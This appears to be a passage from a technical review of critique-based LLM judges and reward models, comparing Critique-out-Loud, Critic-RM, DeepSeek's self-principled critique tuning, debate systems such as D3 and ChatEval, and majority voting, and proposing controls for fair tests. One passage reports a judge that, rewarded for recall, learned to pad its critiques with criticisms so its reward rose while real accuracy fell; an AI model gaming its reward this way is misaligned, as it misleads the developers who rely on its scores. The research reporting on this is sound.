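On the original *RewardBench*, training to write a critique before scoring raised accuracy by 4.65 points for Llama 3 8B and 5.84 points for Llama 3 70B, compared with training the same models to score directly. The direct scorers were trained only on the large model's labels, so some of the gain may come from training on its critiques rather than from writing a critique before scoring.

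When the second training step used the large model's critiques instead of the model's own to train the reward head, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the 8B model and 3.03 for the 70B model. This left the 8B model about a point less accurate than the version with no critique. Its reward head had learned to score with better critiques than the ones it later received.

### Critic-RM

Ankner and colleagues' method needs a stronger model to write the first critiques. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed this requirement. Their system, Critic-RM, has Llama 3.1 70B write ten critiques of each answer and give a score from 1 to 10 with each. It keeps a pair of answers only if the preferred one has the higher average score.

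The model then improves the remaining critiques by either summarising the ten critiques of an answer, which should drop complaints found in only one, or grading each critique and keeping the best two. Training starts with critique writing alone and gradually shifts weight to scoring, because reward heads tend to overfit when trained on the same pairs too often.

Yu and colleagues trained the other designs on the same preference data. The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench.

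| Design | Single score | Average over 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 86.4% | – |
| Critique-out-Loud | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| Critic-RM, best critiques | 90.5% | 91.0% |

Critique-out-Loud gained only 1.2 points in Yu and colleagues' test, far less than Ankner and colleagues found with a 70B model. Yu and colleagues used different data and started from a newer model that already followed instructions, and either difference could explain the smaller gain.

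Most of Critic-RM's lead over direct scoring came from safety questions, where it gained more than 10 points. It gained between 1 and 5 points on trickier chat and on reasoning, and scored slightly lower than direct scoring on ordinary chat. On three benchmarks unlike its training data, it led by 1.1 to 4.6 points. Results were poor without the filter on pairs, especially on trickier chat, so the quality of the critiques seems to matter as well as their presence.

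### DeepSeek's self-principled critique tuning

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek judge that writes criteria suited to the question, critiques each answer against them, and then gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. The judge has no reward head, so it writes the scores as text.

Training starts with evaluations that the model generated itself and that rank the best answer highest. It leaves out questions that the model always gets right. The model then writes new evaluations, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely. An evaluation of several answers earns a reward of +1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise.

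Models without this training gained less reliably from writing their own criteria. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on RewardBench's harder chat questions without criteria and 75.9% with its own. Its score rose to 77.8% when Liu and colleagues kept only the criteria that had led to correct scores, but choosing those required knowing the right answers. The trained DeepSeek judge's average across four benchmarks rose from 67.5% without criteria to 69.9% with its own.

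Liu and colleagues also trained a score-only model and a Critique-out-Loud model from the same base, Gemma 2 27B. In the table, "human votes" is PPE Preference, a benchmark of people's choices between chatbot answers; "correctness" is PPE Correctness, which uses tasks with checkable answers; and RMB is a broader reward-model benchmark.

| Judge | RewardBench | Human votes | Correctness | RMB | Average |
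|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Critique-out-Loud | 82.0% | 67.1% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek, one evaluation | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek, 32 evaluations | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek, best 16 of 32 | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

Adding a critique to the score-only design barely changed the average, because a gain on RMB offset a loss on correctness. The score-only model also agreed with human votes more often than any judge that wrote critiques. The DeepSeek judge would have looked much better in a study that reported only RewardBench.

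### Sampling several critiques

For the last two rows, the DeepSeek judge evaluated the answers 32 times, and the software added up the scores. This raised the judge's average by 1.1 points over a single evaluation that always used the model's most likely wording. Liu and colleagues report a larger gain of 3.1 points, but they measure it against a single evaluation with some randomness in its wording, which scored only 67.9%.

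Choosing among the evaluations helped more, raising the gain over a single evaluation to 2.9 points. A separate reward model predicted which evaluations had ranked the answers correctly, and the software added up the scores from only the best 16.

Extra critiques barely improved Critique-out-Loud. In Ankner and colleagues' tests, averaging over up to 16 critiques helped only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.7 points. On those questions, accuracy improved consistently only for answers one or two sentences long, and it declined for longer answers after eight critiques. Liu and colleagues found that the model's scores barely changed between samples, even when the critiques changed a lot. The critique may therefore have had little influence on the score.

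### Right verdicts with wrong critiques

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning rewards only the verdict, which works poorly as a test of the critique when there are two options. Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses. Training rewards the critiques behind those guesses as much as the sound ones. (DeepSeekMath-V2 needed its meta-verifier for a similar reason.)

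Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens. They used HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs for which people wrote critiques as well as choosing the better answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main arguments from the human critique and the judge's critique, leaving out trivial complaints, and compared them. If the judge makes *n* arguments, the person makes *h*, and they have *k* in common, then

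precision = *k*/*n*, recall = *k*/*h*, F1 = 2*k*/(*n* + *h*).

Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if its F1 was 0.5 or lower. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of the 7B judge RM-R1's. This mismatch was very rare on maths problems, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number. In one example, a judge preferred the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and called both factually correct. The human critic had preferred it because the other answer contained historical errors.

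These rates are only as reliable as the human critiques, which can leave out valid points. Wang and colleagues checked the measure on 49 critiques they labelled by hand, and it classified 45 correctly. Gemini also assessed its own critiques in the main comparison, so its lower rate may partly reflect bias towards its own output.

### Rewarding overlap with human critiques

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that included the critique. An unreadable reply earns −1 and a wrong verdict earns 0. A right verdict earns

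*R* = 1 + λ*R*_critique,

where *R*_critique is 1 if the F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ is between 0 and 1. For the large share of the training data that had no human critiques, a second model predicted the reward. It kept learning throughout, because its predictions became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

An earlier version rewarded recall alone, and the judge learned to list far too many criticisms. Its reward went up while its benchmark results got worse. With F1, the judge eventually began repeating the same criticism during long training runs, so Wang and colleagues had the model that compared the critiques also check for repetition.

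Rewarding the critique raised a 7B judge's accuracy on all seven benchmarks. On Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 57.6%. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.2 points, but the gains on the individual benchmarks average about 1.9. The judge also became more critical in its language, using "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

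Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reward the critique in more detail. Using 12,000 human critiques, they trained a second model to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A third model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With *m* matched points, *u* missing and *e* incorrect,

precision = *m*/(*m* + *e*), recall = *m*/(*m* + *u* + *e*), F1 = 2*m*/(2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

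The reward for a correct verdict is 1 + λF1. If every attempt at a pair fails, the judge sees the marked list and tries again, without being told which answer is better.

This version of precision doesn't penalise a false complaint about something outside the list. In the free-bus example, the critic found all three real problems and added two false alarms. If the list contained exactly those three problems, the critique would get a perfect F1 of 1. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, it would get 0.75 if every problem counted as a main argument.

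### Results on RewardBench 2

The original RewardBench scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 harder cases on factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Li and colleagues used several methods to train two small models on the same 60,000 pairs.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B: RewardBench 2 | Average of 7 tests | Gemma 3 12B: RewardBench 2 | Average of 7 tests |
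|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 62.9% | 44.1% | 63.1% |
| Verdict rewarded | 62.3% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 67.4% |
| Overlap with human critiques also rewarded (Wang and colleagues' method) | 61.5% | 66.3% | 54.8% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 65.4% | 69.2% | 59.9% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH beat verdict-only training by about 3 points on average, but Wang and colleagues' method made almost no difference. This doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result, because they used more data and other models, and their method may not have been tuned as carefully as EnGRICH in this comparison. EnGRICH also used a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, to turn the human critiques into lists of points and to supply example markings.

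Removing the critique's share of the reward made the Gemma version of EnGRICH worse at both verdicts and critiques. Its score on RewardBench 2 fell from 59.9% to 56.9%, and the share of its correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%.

However, every judge in the table writes a critique, so the table can't show whether a critique is better than none. Wang and colleagues list some score-only models for reference, and one with 8 billion parameters scored 80.0% on RewardBench 2. Their 32B judge scored 78.7%, although it did better on average over the seven benchmarks (73.0% against 67.7%). GPT-5, which they only prompted, scored 83.4% on RewardBench 2. These models had different training data, so the differences in their scores are weak evidence about the effect of the critique.

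### What carries over to prompting

Training can teach a judge how much weight to give its own critiques. If it tends to criticize harmless repetition, for example, it can learn to give those criticisms little weight when it scores. A prompted grader that receives its critique from a separate critic has no record of how often that critic is right.

The closest trained equivalent is a reward model that reads critiques from a separate critic. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues tested this design in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024). Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised a 7B reward model's accuracy on reasoning from 55% to 75%. Critiques from the much weaker LLaMA 2 7B Chat lowered it to 43%, and lowered accuracy on safety from 60% to 39%. The same weak critic barely affected a 35B reward model, whose accuracy fell one point on safety and rose two on reasoning.

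These results call for some caution, because without critiques both reward models scored 25% or less on ordinary chat, far below what guessing would achieve. Yu and colleagues trained a 70B model with the same design and found a much smaller gain, from 86.4% to 87.3% on RewardBench. Even so, a poor critic hurt a small grader that had been trained on critiques, so a small grader without that training may be at least as vulnerable.

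The warning about verdicts also applies to prompted pipelines. A developer who checks only the grades can't tell whether the critic found the real faults, so some of the critiques need checking too. This is much easier with human critiques for comparison. When Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess their 49 labelled critiques, it classified 45 correctly with the human versions and 36 without them. GPT-5 mini classified only 24 correctly without them. A filter that relies on a model to judge critiques without human ones for comparison may therefore make many mistakes.

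A developer can partly make up for the missing training by using human-graded texts to decide how much each kind of complaint should lower the grade. The developer should set these weights again after switching critics, even to a better one, because Ankner and colleagues' 8B model did worse when the critiques it scored with differed from the ones it had learned from.

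## Whether the gain survives a fair comparison

Adding a critic to a judge also means more model calls, more written reasoning and a longer prompt, and many published systems also combine the votes of several judges. Any of these could bring grades closer to human ones even if the criticism were useless. A comparison can also overstate the critic's value if the judge working alone has a poor prompt, or if the pipeline's final verdict comes from a stronger model than any of the judges it is compared with.

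*CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the last problem. Several models score a text separately, then discuss their scores for up to three rounds. If they still disagree, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decides. On the SummEval summaries, this system matched human scores more often than Claude 3 Sonnet alone, by 0.1 to 3 percentage points depending on the criterion. But Qian and colleagues did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, so the stronger final judge could account for the whole gain. On consistency with the article, the older Mistral Large alone matched human scores 55.9% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the system.

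### D3: advocates, a judge and a jury

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) reports a much larger gain. D3 compares two answers to a question. Advocates argue for each answer, a judge scores the arguments on six criteria, and five jurors read the transcript and vote. The jurors are copies of one model with different personas, such as a retired ethics professor and a social worker. In the one-round version, three advocates per answer write separate defences, which the system merges. In the longer version, one advocate per answer argues over several rounds, using the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument.

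GPT-4 Turbo played every role. The table gives agreement with people on MT-Bench.

| System | Accuracy | Kappa | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 0.45 | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 0.52 | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 0.58 | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 0.60 | 4,650 |

Harrasse and colleagues then varied the jury in the one-round version.

| Jury | Accuracy | Kappa | Same verdict after swapping the answers |
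|---|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 0.45 | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 0.47 | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 0.54 | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 0.58 | 94.8% |

One juror without a persona had identical accuracy and kappa to the single judge. The paper does not make clear whether that juror read the debate, although its description of the system says every juror votes on the transcript. If this juror did read it, the debate added nothing, and the whole gain came from the extra votes and the personas. If not, going from one juror to five added both the debate and four more votes, and no row isolates the debate's effect.

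The jurors' agreement with each other gives some support to the second reading. On average, two of the five jurors with personas gave the same verdict 89.5% of the time, and jurors who agree that often can't gain much from a majority vote. The gain is largest if every disagreement is a three-to-two split that the majority gets right. In such a split, 6 of the 10 pairs of jurors disagree and 2 of the 5 jurors are outvoted. With 10.5% of pairs disagreeing, the vote can therefore be at most 0.105 × (2/5) / (6/10), or 7 points, more accurate than the average juror. The average juror on the panel was therefore right at least 78% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the juror working alone, and reading the debate could explain the difference.

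The figures may also contain errors. The one-round version of D3 scored 80.6% on objective questions and 80.9% on subjective ones, yet 85.1% overall. The overall score can't be higher than both unless some questions belong to neither group and D3 did much better on those.

The single judge was also a weak baseline. Its prompt described the task as scoring a debate and asked for marks for addressing the opponent's points, although there was no opponent. It also asked for the scores before the explanation. With an ordinary prompt, an earlier GPT-4 judge tested by Zheng and colleagues agreed with people on 85% of first-turn MT-Bench votes, about as often as D3's one-round version. That figure isn't directly comparable because it leaves out ties, including pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. But if a judge guessed on 18.3% of pairs, the share on which D3's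 single judge was inconsistent, and was 85% accurate on the rest, it would still be right on about 79% overall, well above the single judge's 72.5%.

D3's gain shrank when a different model, Llama 3 70B, was used for every role on 100 MT-Bench questions. Its lead over a single judge fell from 12.6 points to 5.6, and its lead over ChatEval fell from 6.9 to 0.8.

Harrasse and colleagues also offer a proof that using several advocates widens the gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer, as long as defences of the better answer tend to score higher. The proof assumes that taking the best of several defences raises the better answer's score more than the worse answer's, which isn't always true. Suppose every defence of the better answer scores 19 out of 20, while a defence of the worse answer is equally likely to score 10 or 18. With one defence each, the average gap is 5 points.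 With the best of three, the gap falls to 2 points, because the worse answer has three chances to score 18.

### A replication with a better prompt

An earlier paper on D3's multi-round method used the same baseline prompt and reported gains of 6% to 8%. Burleigh (2025), in *A test of the Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) method*, objected to that prompt, which leaves the model to add up its own scores and contains no instruction to reason about each criterion first. In Burleigh's replacement, the judge analyses each criterion before scoring it from 0 to 10, and software averages the scores.

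Burleigh had GPT-4o mini judge 500 pairs of MT-Bench conversations. The model agreed more with the human voters when it used the improved single prompt (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.364) than when it used the debate method (0.215). This appears to reverse the original result.

But the posted code does not test advocacy properly. It sends the advocates' arguments to a scoring prompt that has no place for them, so the judge scores the conversations without seeing them. The instructions also tell both advocates to argue for the same candidate. In this code, the debate method amounts to running the single judge's prompt two to four times and averaging the scores. With the model's randomness set to zero, this should have produced nearly the same verdicts as one run, so these faults don't explain why agreement was so much lower. The program also reuses results saved from earlier runs, so some of the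 published figures may come from a different version of the code.

Burleigh did not run the original baseline prompt either, so the experiment can't show how much the new prompt helped. The post's more useful point is that a system that scores the texts over several rounds should be compared with a single judge that scores them the same number of times and averages the results.

### Debating and voting

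Other researchers have compared debate with collecting several opinions. Feng and colleagues tested ChatEval on SAGE, their benchmark for measuring contradictory verdicts. Copies of one model played a critic, a psychologist and a scientist, and debated which answer was better. The table shows how unstable the verdicts were when the two answers swapped places, and lower is better.

| Model | Answers being compared | Single judge | ChatEval |
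|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Varied in quality | 0.129 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-4B | Similar in quality | 0.386 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B | Varied in quality | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-30B | Similar in quality | 0.649 | 0.518 |

Debate made the judges less consistent in every case but the last, and that improvement may not be real. In the benchmark's main results, the same Qwen3-30B model working alone has an instability of only 0.413 on similar answers, which is lower than with ChatEval. Feng and colleagues also tried one round of debate instead of two, a member of the public instead of the psychologist, and having the judges speak simultaneously instead of in turn. All three variants were less consistent than a single judge.

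These results measure consistency, so they don't contradict the earlier evidence for ChatEval, which was about correlation with human judgements. According to Yu, ChatEval originally improved that correlation by roughly 10% to 16% over a single judge.

Panels, in which different models judge separately and software combines their verdicts, did slightly better than their best member alone. On similar answers, a panel of three strong models had an instability of 0.245, compared with 0.250 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. A panel of three weaker models had an instability of 0.400, compared with 0.415 for its best member. The gains were somewhat larger on answers that varied in quality (7% and 13%). But a panel needs three times as many verdicts, and Feng and colleagues did not compare it with three runs of its best member.

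*Debate or Vote* (2025) measures how much of debate's gain comes from having several answers and how much comes from communication. Across seven benchmarks, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, and a majority vote among copies that never communicated averaged 76.9%. Voting accounted for most of the improvement that earlier work had credited to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly found that debate beat voting only slightly on reasoning problems, because its wins and losses largely cancelled out. It also notes that earlier studies of debate, including ChatEval, did not give the alternatives the same computing budget as debate.

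There are theoretical arguments on both sides, which *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises. In one model, similar agents update their beliefs after seeing each other's answers. If *p*ₜ is an agent's chance of being right after round *t*, then

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *p*ₜ] = *p*ₜ.

In one model of debate, discussion changes what individual agents believe but on average does not bring them closer to the truth. In another, which treats each response as evidence about an underlying concept, a debate's final answer beats the initial vote under some conditions. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that judges should debate because a majority vote can fail even when some of them are right.

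The two models differ on whether the agents can learn anything from each other besides how many of them hold each view. A critique that only adds another opinion helps about as much as one more vote, but one that points to an error the grader can confirm helps more. This may be why the critic's first message helped some of Elasky and colleagues' judges so much on code and puzzles.

### What a single judge can gain without a critic

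Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured how much simple changes can improve a judge. The judge scored four answers to each of 1,753 RewardBench 2 questions, rating each answer separately from 1 to 10. It counted as correct on a question if the right answer got the highest score. The standard prompt already asked for a short explanation before each score. They added one sentence about what mattered for the type of question. For maths, for example, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning, steps and final answer were correct. They also averaged eight scores for each answer instead of using one. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

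| Set-up | Accuracy | Ties | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| One score, extra sentence | 74.7% | 17.4% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5% | 4.5% | 5.0 |
| Average of eight scores, extra sentence | 83.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |

The best result came from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached 85.8% with both changes at 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score. About 70% of the benefit of averaging came from the first three scores.

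Some of that benefit is only tie-breaking, because a tie counted as wrong even when the right answer shared the top score. If every tie was between the right answer and one wrong one, breaking ties at random would have given a single score 81.9% accuracy and the average of eight 83.8%, a gain of about 2 points instead of 9.8. The improvement in judgement is probably between 2 and 9.8 points. A critic could produce the same kind of tie-breaking gain just by leading the grader to use more of the scale.

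Averaging also removed most of the benefit of another technique. When Lail and Markham showed the judge a bad answer with its score as a reference point, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.8% when the judge scored once, but only from 81.5% to 81.7% when eight of its scores were averaged. The extra sentence still added 2.1 points with eight scores. A critique could behave like either technique, so a gain over a single score doesn't show that it would still help after averaging. Lail and Markham did not test a critic, and they turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have provided some of the same benefit as averaging.

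*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. The judges, two small models called Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion of a rubric. Writing the critique after the verdict was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. Compared with that format, writing the critique first made the judges better at spotting unmet criteria but worse at recognising met ones. The paper took the majority vote of three stronger models, rather than human judgment, as the correct verdict, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the judges agree with people.

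Zhang and colleagues also trained small models on the judges' verdicts. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best or joint-best results in 12 of 16 comparisons, compared with three for giving the critique first and three for writing no critique. If a model doesn't reason before it answers, a critique written after the verdict can't influence that verdict. With Qwen2.5-3B, putting the verdict first beat writing no critique by as much as 2 points, and this gain must therefore have come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. So when adding a critic raises agreement by a point or two, the criticism itself may not be the cause.

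### A critic compared with a vote

*RTLC — Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique* (Morandi, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a critic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. One answer in each pair is objectively right, so guessing scores 50% on average. Most versions of the prompt asked the model to explain the topic to a beginner, find the gaps in its explanation and fix them before choosing an answer.

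| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers with a single letter | 64.6% |
| Explains the topic and criticises its own judgement, in one call | 70.4% |
| Explains the topic, then answers | 74.0% |
| Majority vote of ten such answers | 77.7% |
| A critic reads all ten and decides | 78.6% |

Of the 14-point headline gain, 9.4 points came from letting the model explain before answering. Morandi estimates that the output format alone accounts for about 3 of those 9.4 points. Voting added another 3.7 points, and replacing the vote with a critic added 0.9, which is three pairs out of 350. Asking the model to criticise itself in the same call scored 3.6 points lower than the explanation alone. The full system wrote about 6,500 tokens per pair, compared with about five for the plain judge.

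The paper also reports that the critic and the vote disagreed on 24 pairs, and that the critic was right on 18 of them. That would put the critic 12 pairs ahead, a gain of 3.4 points instead of 0.9. The software could not read the critic's verdict on about five pairs and marked those wrong, which can explain only part of the difference. The critic also compared ten verdicts rather than listing faults in a text, so the result is only indirect evidence about critique-then-grade prompting.

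### The controls a fair test needs

None of these studies includes all the controls needed to show what a critic's list of problems contributes. A fair test would use the same texts, rubric and grader model in six set-ups and compare the results with human judgements.

| Set-up | How it works |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | Scores the text once, with the best prompt available |
| Averaged grader | Scores the text several times, for the same total cost as a critic and a grader |
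| Self-critique | Lists problems and then scores, in one call |
| Neutral critic | A separate call comments on the text, and the grader reads the comments |
| Adversarial critic | The same, but the critic must find as much fault as it can |
| Swapped critique | The grader reads a critique of a different text |

The averaged grader shows whether the extra computation would be enough without a critic. The number of scores it can average for the same money depends on token prices. Suppose the text and rubric take 1,000 tokens, a critique takes 300, and a score with a short explanation takes 100. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads. The critic then costs as much as reading 2,500 tokens, and the grader, which also reads the critique, costs as much as reading 1,800, for a total of 4,300. A grader alone costs 1,500. The same money therefore pays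 for almost three separate scores, or six if one call can return several scores and the provider charges for reading the text only once. Based on Lail and Markham's results, either number would capture much of the benefit of averaging.

Comparing self-critique with the neutral critic shows whether a separate call matters. Comparing the neutral and adversarial critics, as the DEBATE experiments did, shows what hostility adds, as long as the prompts are otherwise the same and both critics get the same number of rounds. If the critic is a stronger model than the grader, the test should also have the stronger model grade alone, since that may be simpler and just as accurate.

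The swapped critique works like a placebo, resembling a real critique in length, tone and format but describing the wrong text. In the free-bus example, a researcher could pair the short, accurate summary with the critique written for the summary that misreported the council's vote. A grader that checks the complaint about the vote would find it doesn't apply. If the grade falls anyway, the grader is responding to the presence of criticism instead of its content. The critique should be of another answer to the same question, because a grader could easily dismiss complaints about an unrelated subject. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) uses a similar control in tests of whether models give in to peer pressure. It inserts an option letter that looks like an answer but matches none of the available options.

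Researchers should put equal effort into every prompt. A team that spends a month improving its critic and an hour on the plain grader will probably find that the critic helps. Researchers should also develop all the prompts on one set of texts and run the comparison on another.

### How many texts the test needs

Two set-ups that judge the same pairs usually agree on most of them, and only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Let *b* be the share of pairs on which only the critic pipeline is right, and *c* the share on which only the averaged grader is right. Across *n* pairs, the pipeline's gain is *b* − *c*, with a standard error of

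√[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*].

If there are 500 pairs and the verdicts differ on 10% of them, then *b* + *c* is 0.10. For a small gain, the standard error is about √(0.10/500), or 1.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 2.8 points either way, so a measured gain of 2 points could easily be luck. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 4 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain would require about 2,000 pairs.

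In Morandi's comparison, the critic and the majority vote disagreed on 24 of 350 pairs, so the standard error is also about 1.4 points. The 0.9-point gain could therefore easily be due to chance.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so many of 500 pairs drawn from it would share a question, and a judge that misreads a question may get all of its pairs wrong. The true standard error would then probably be larger than 1.4 points. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole questions instead of single pairs when they estimate the error, but adding new questions would improve the test more than adding pairs on the old ones.
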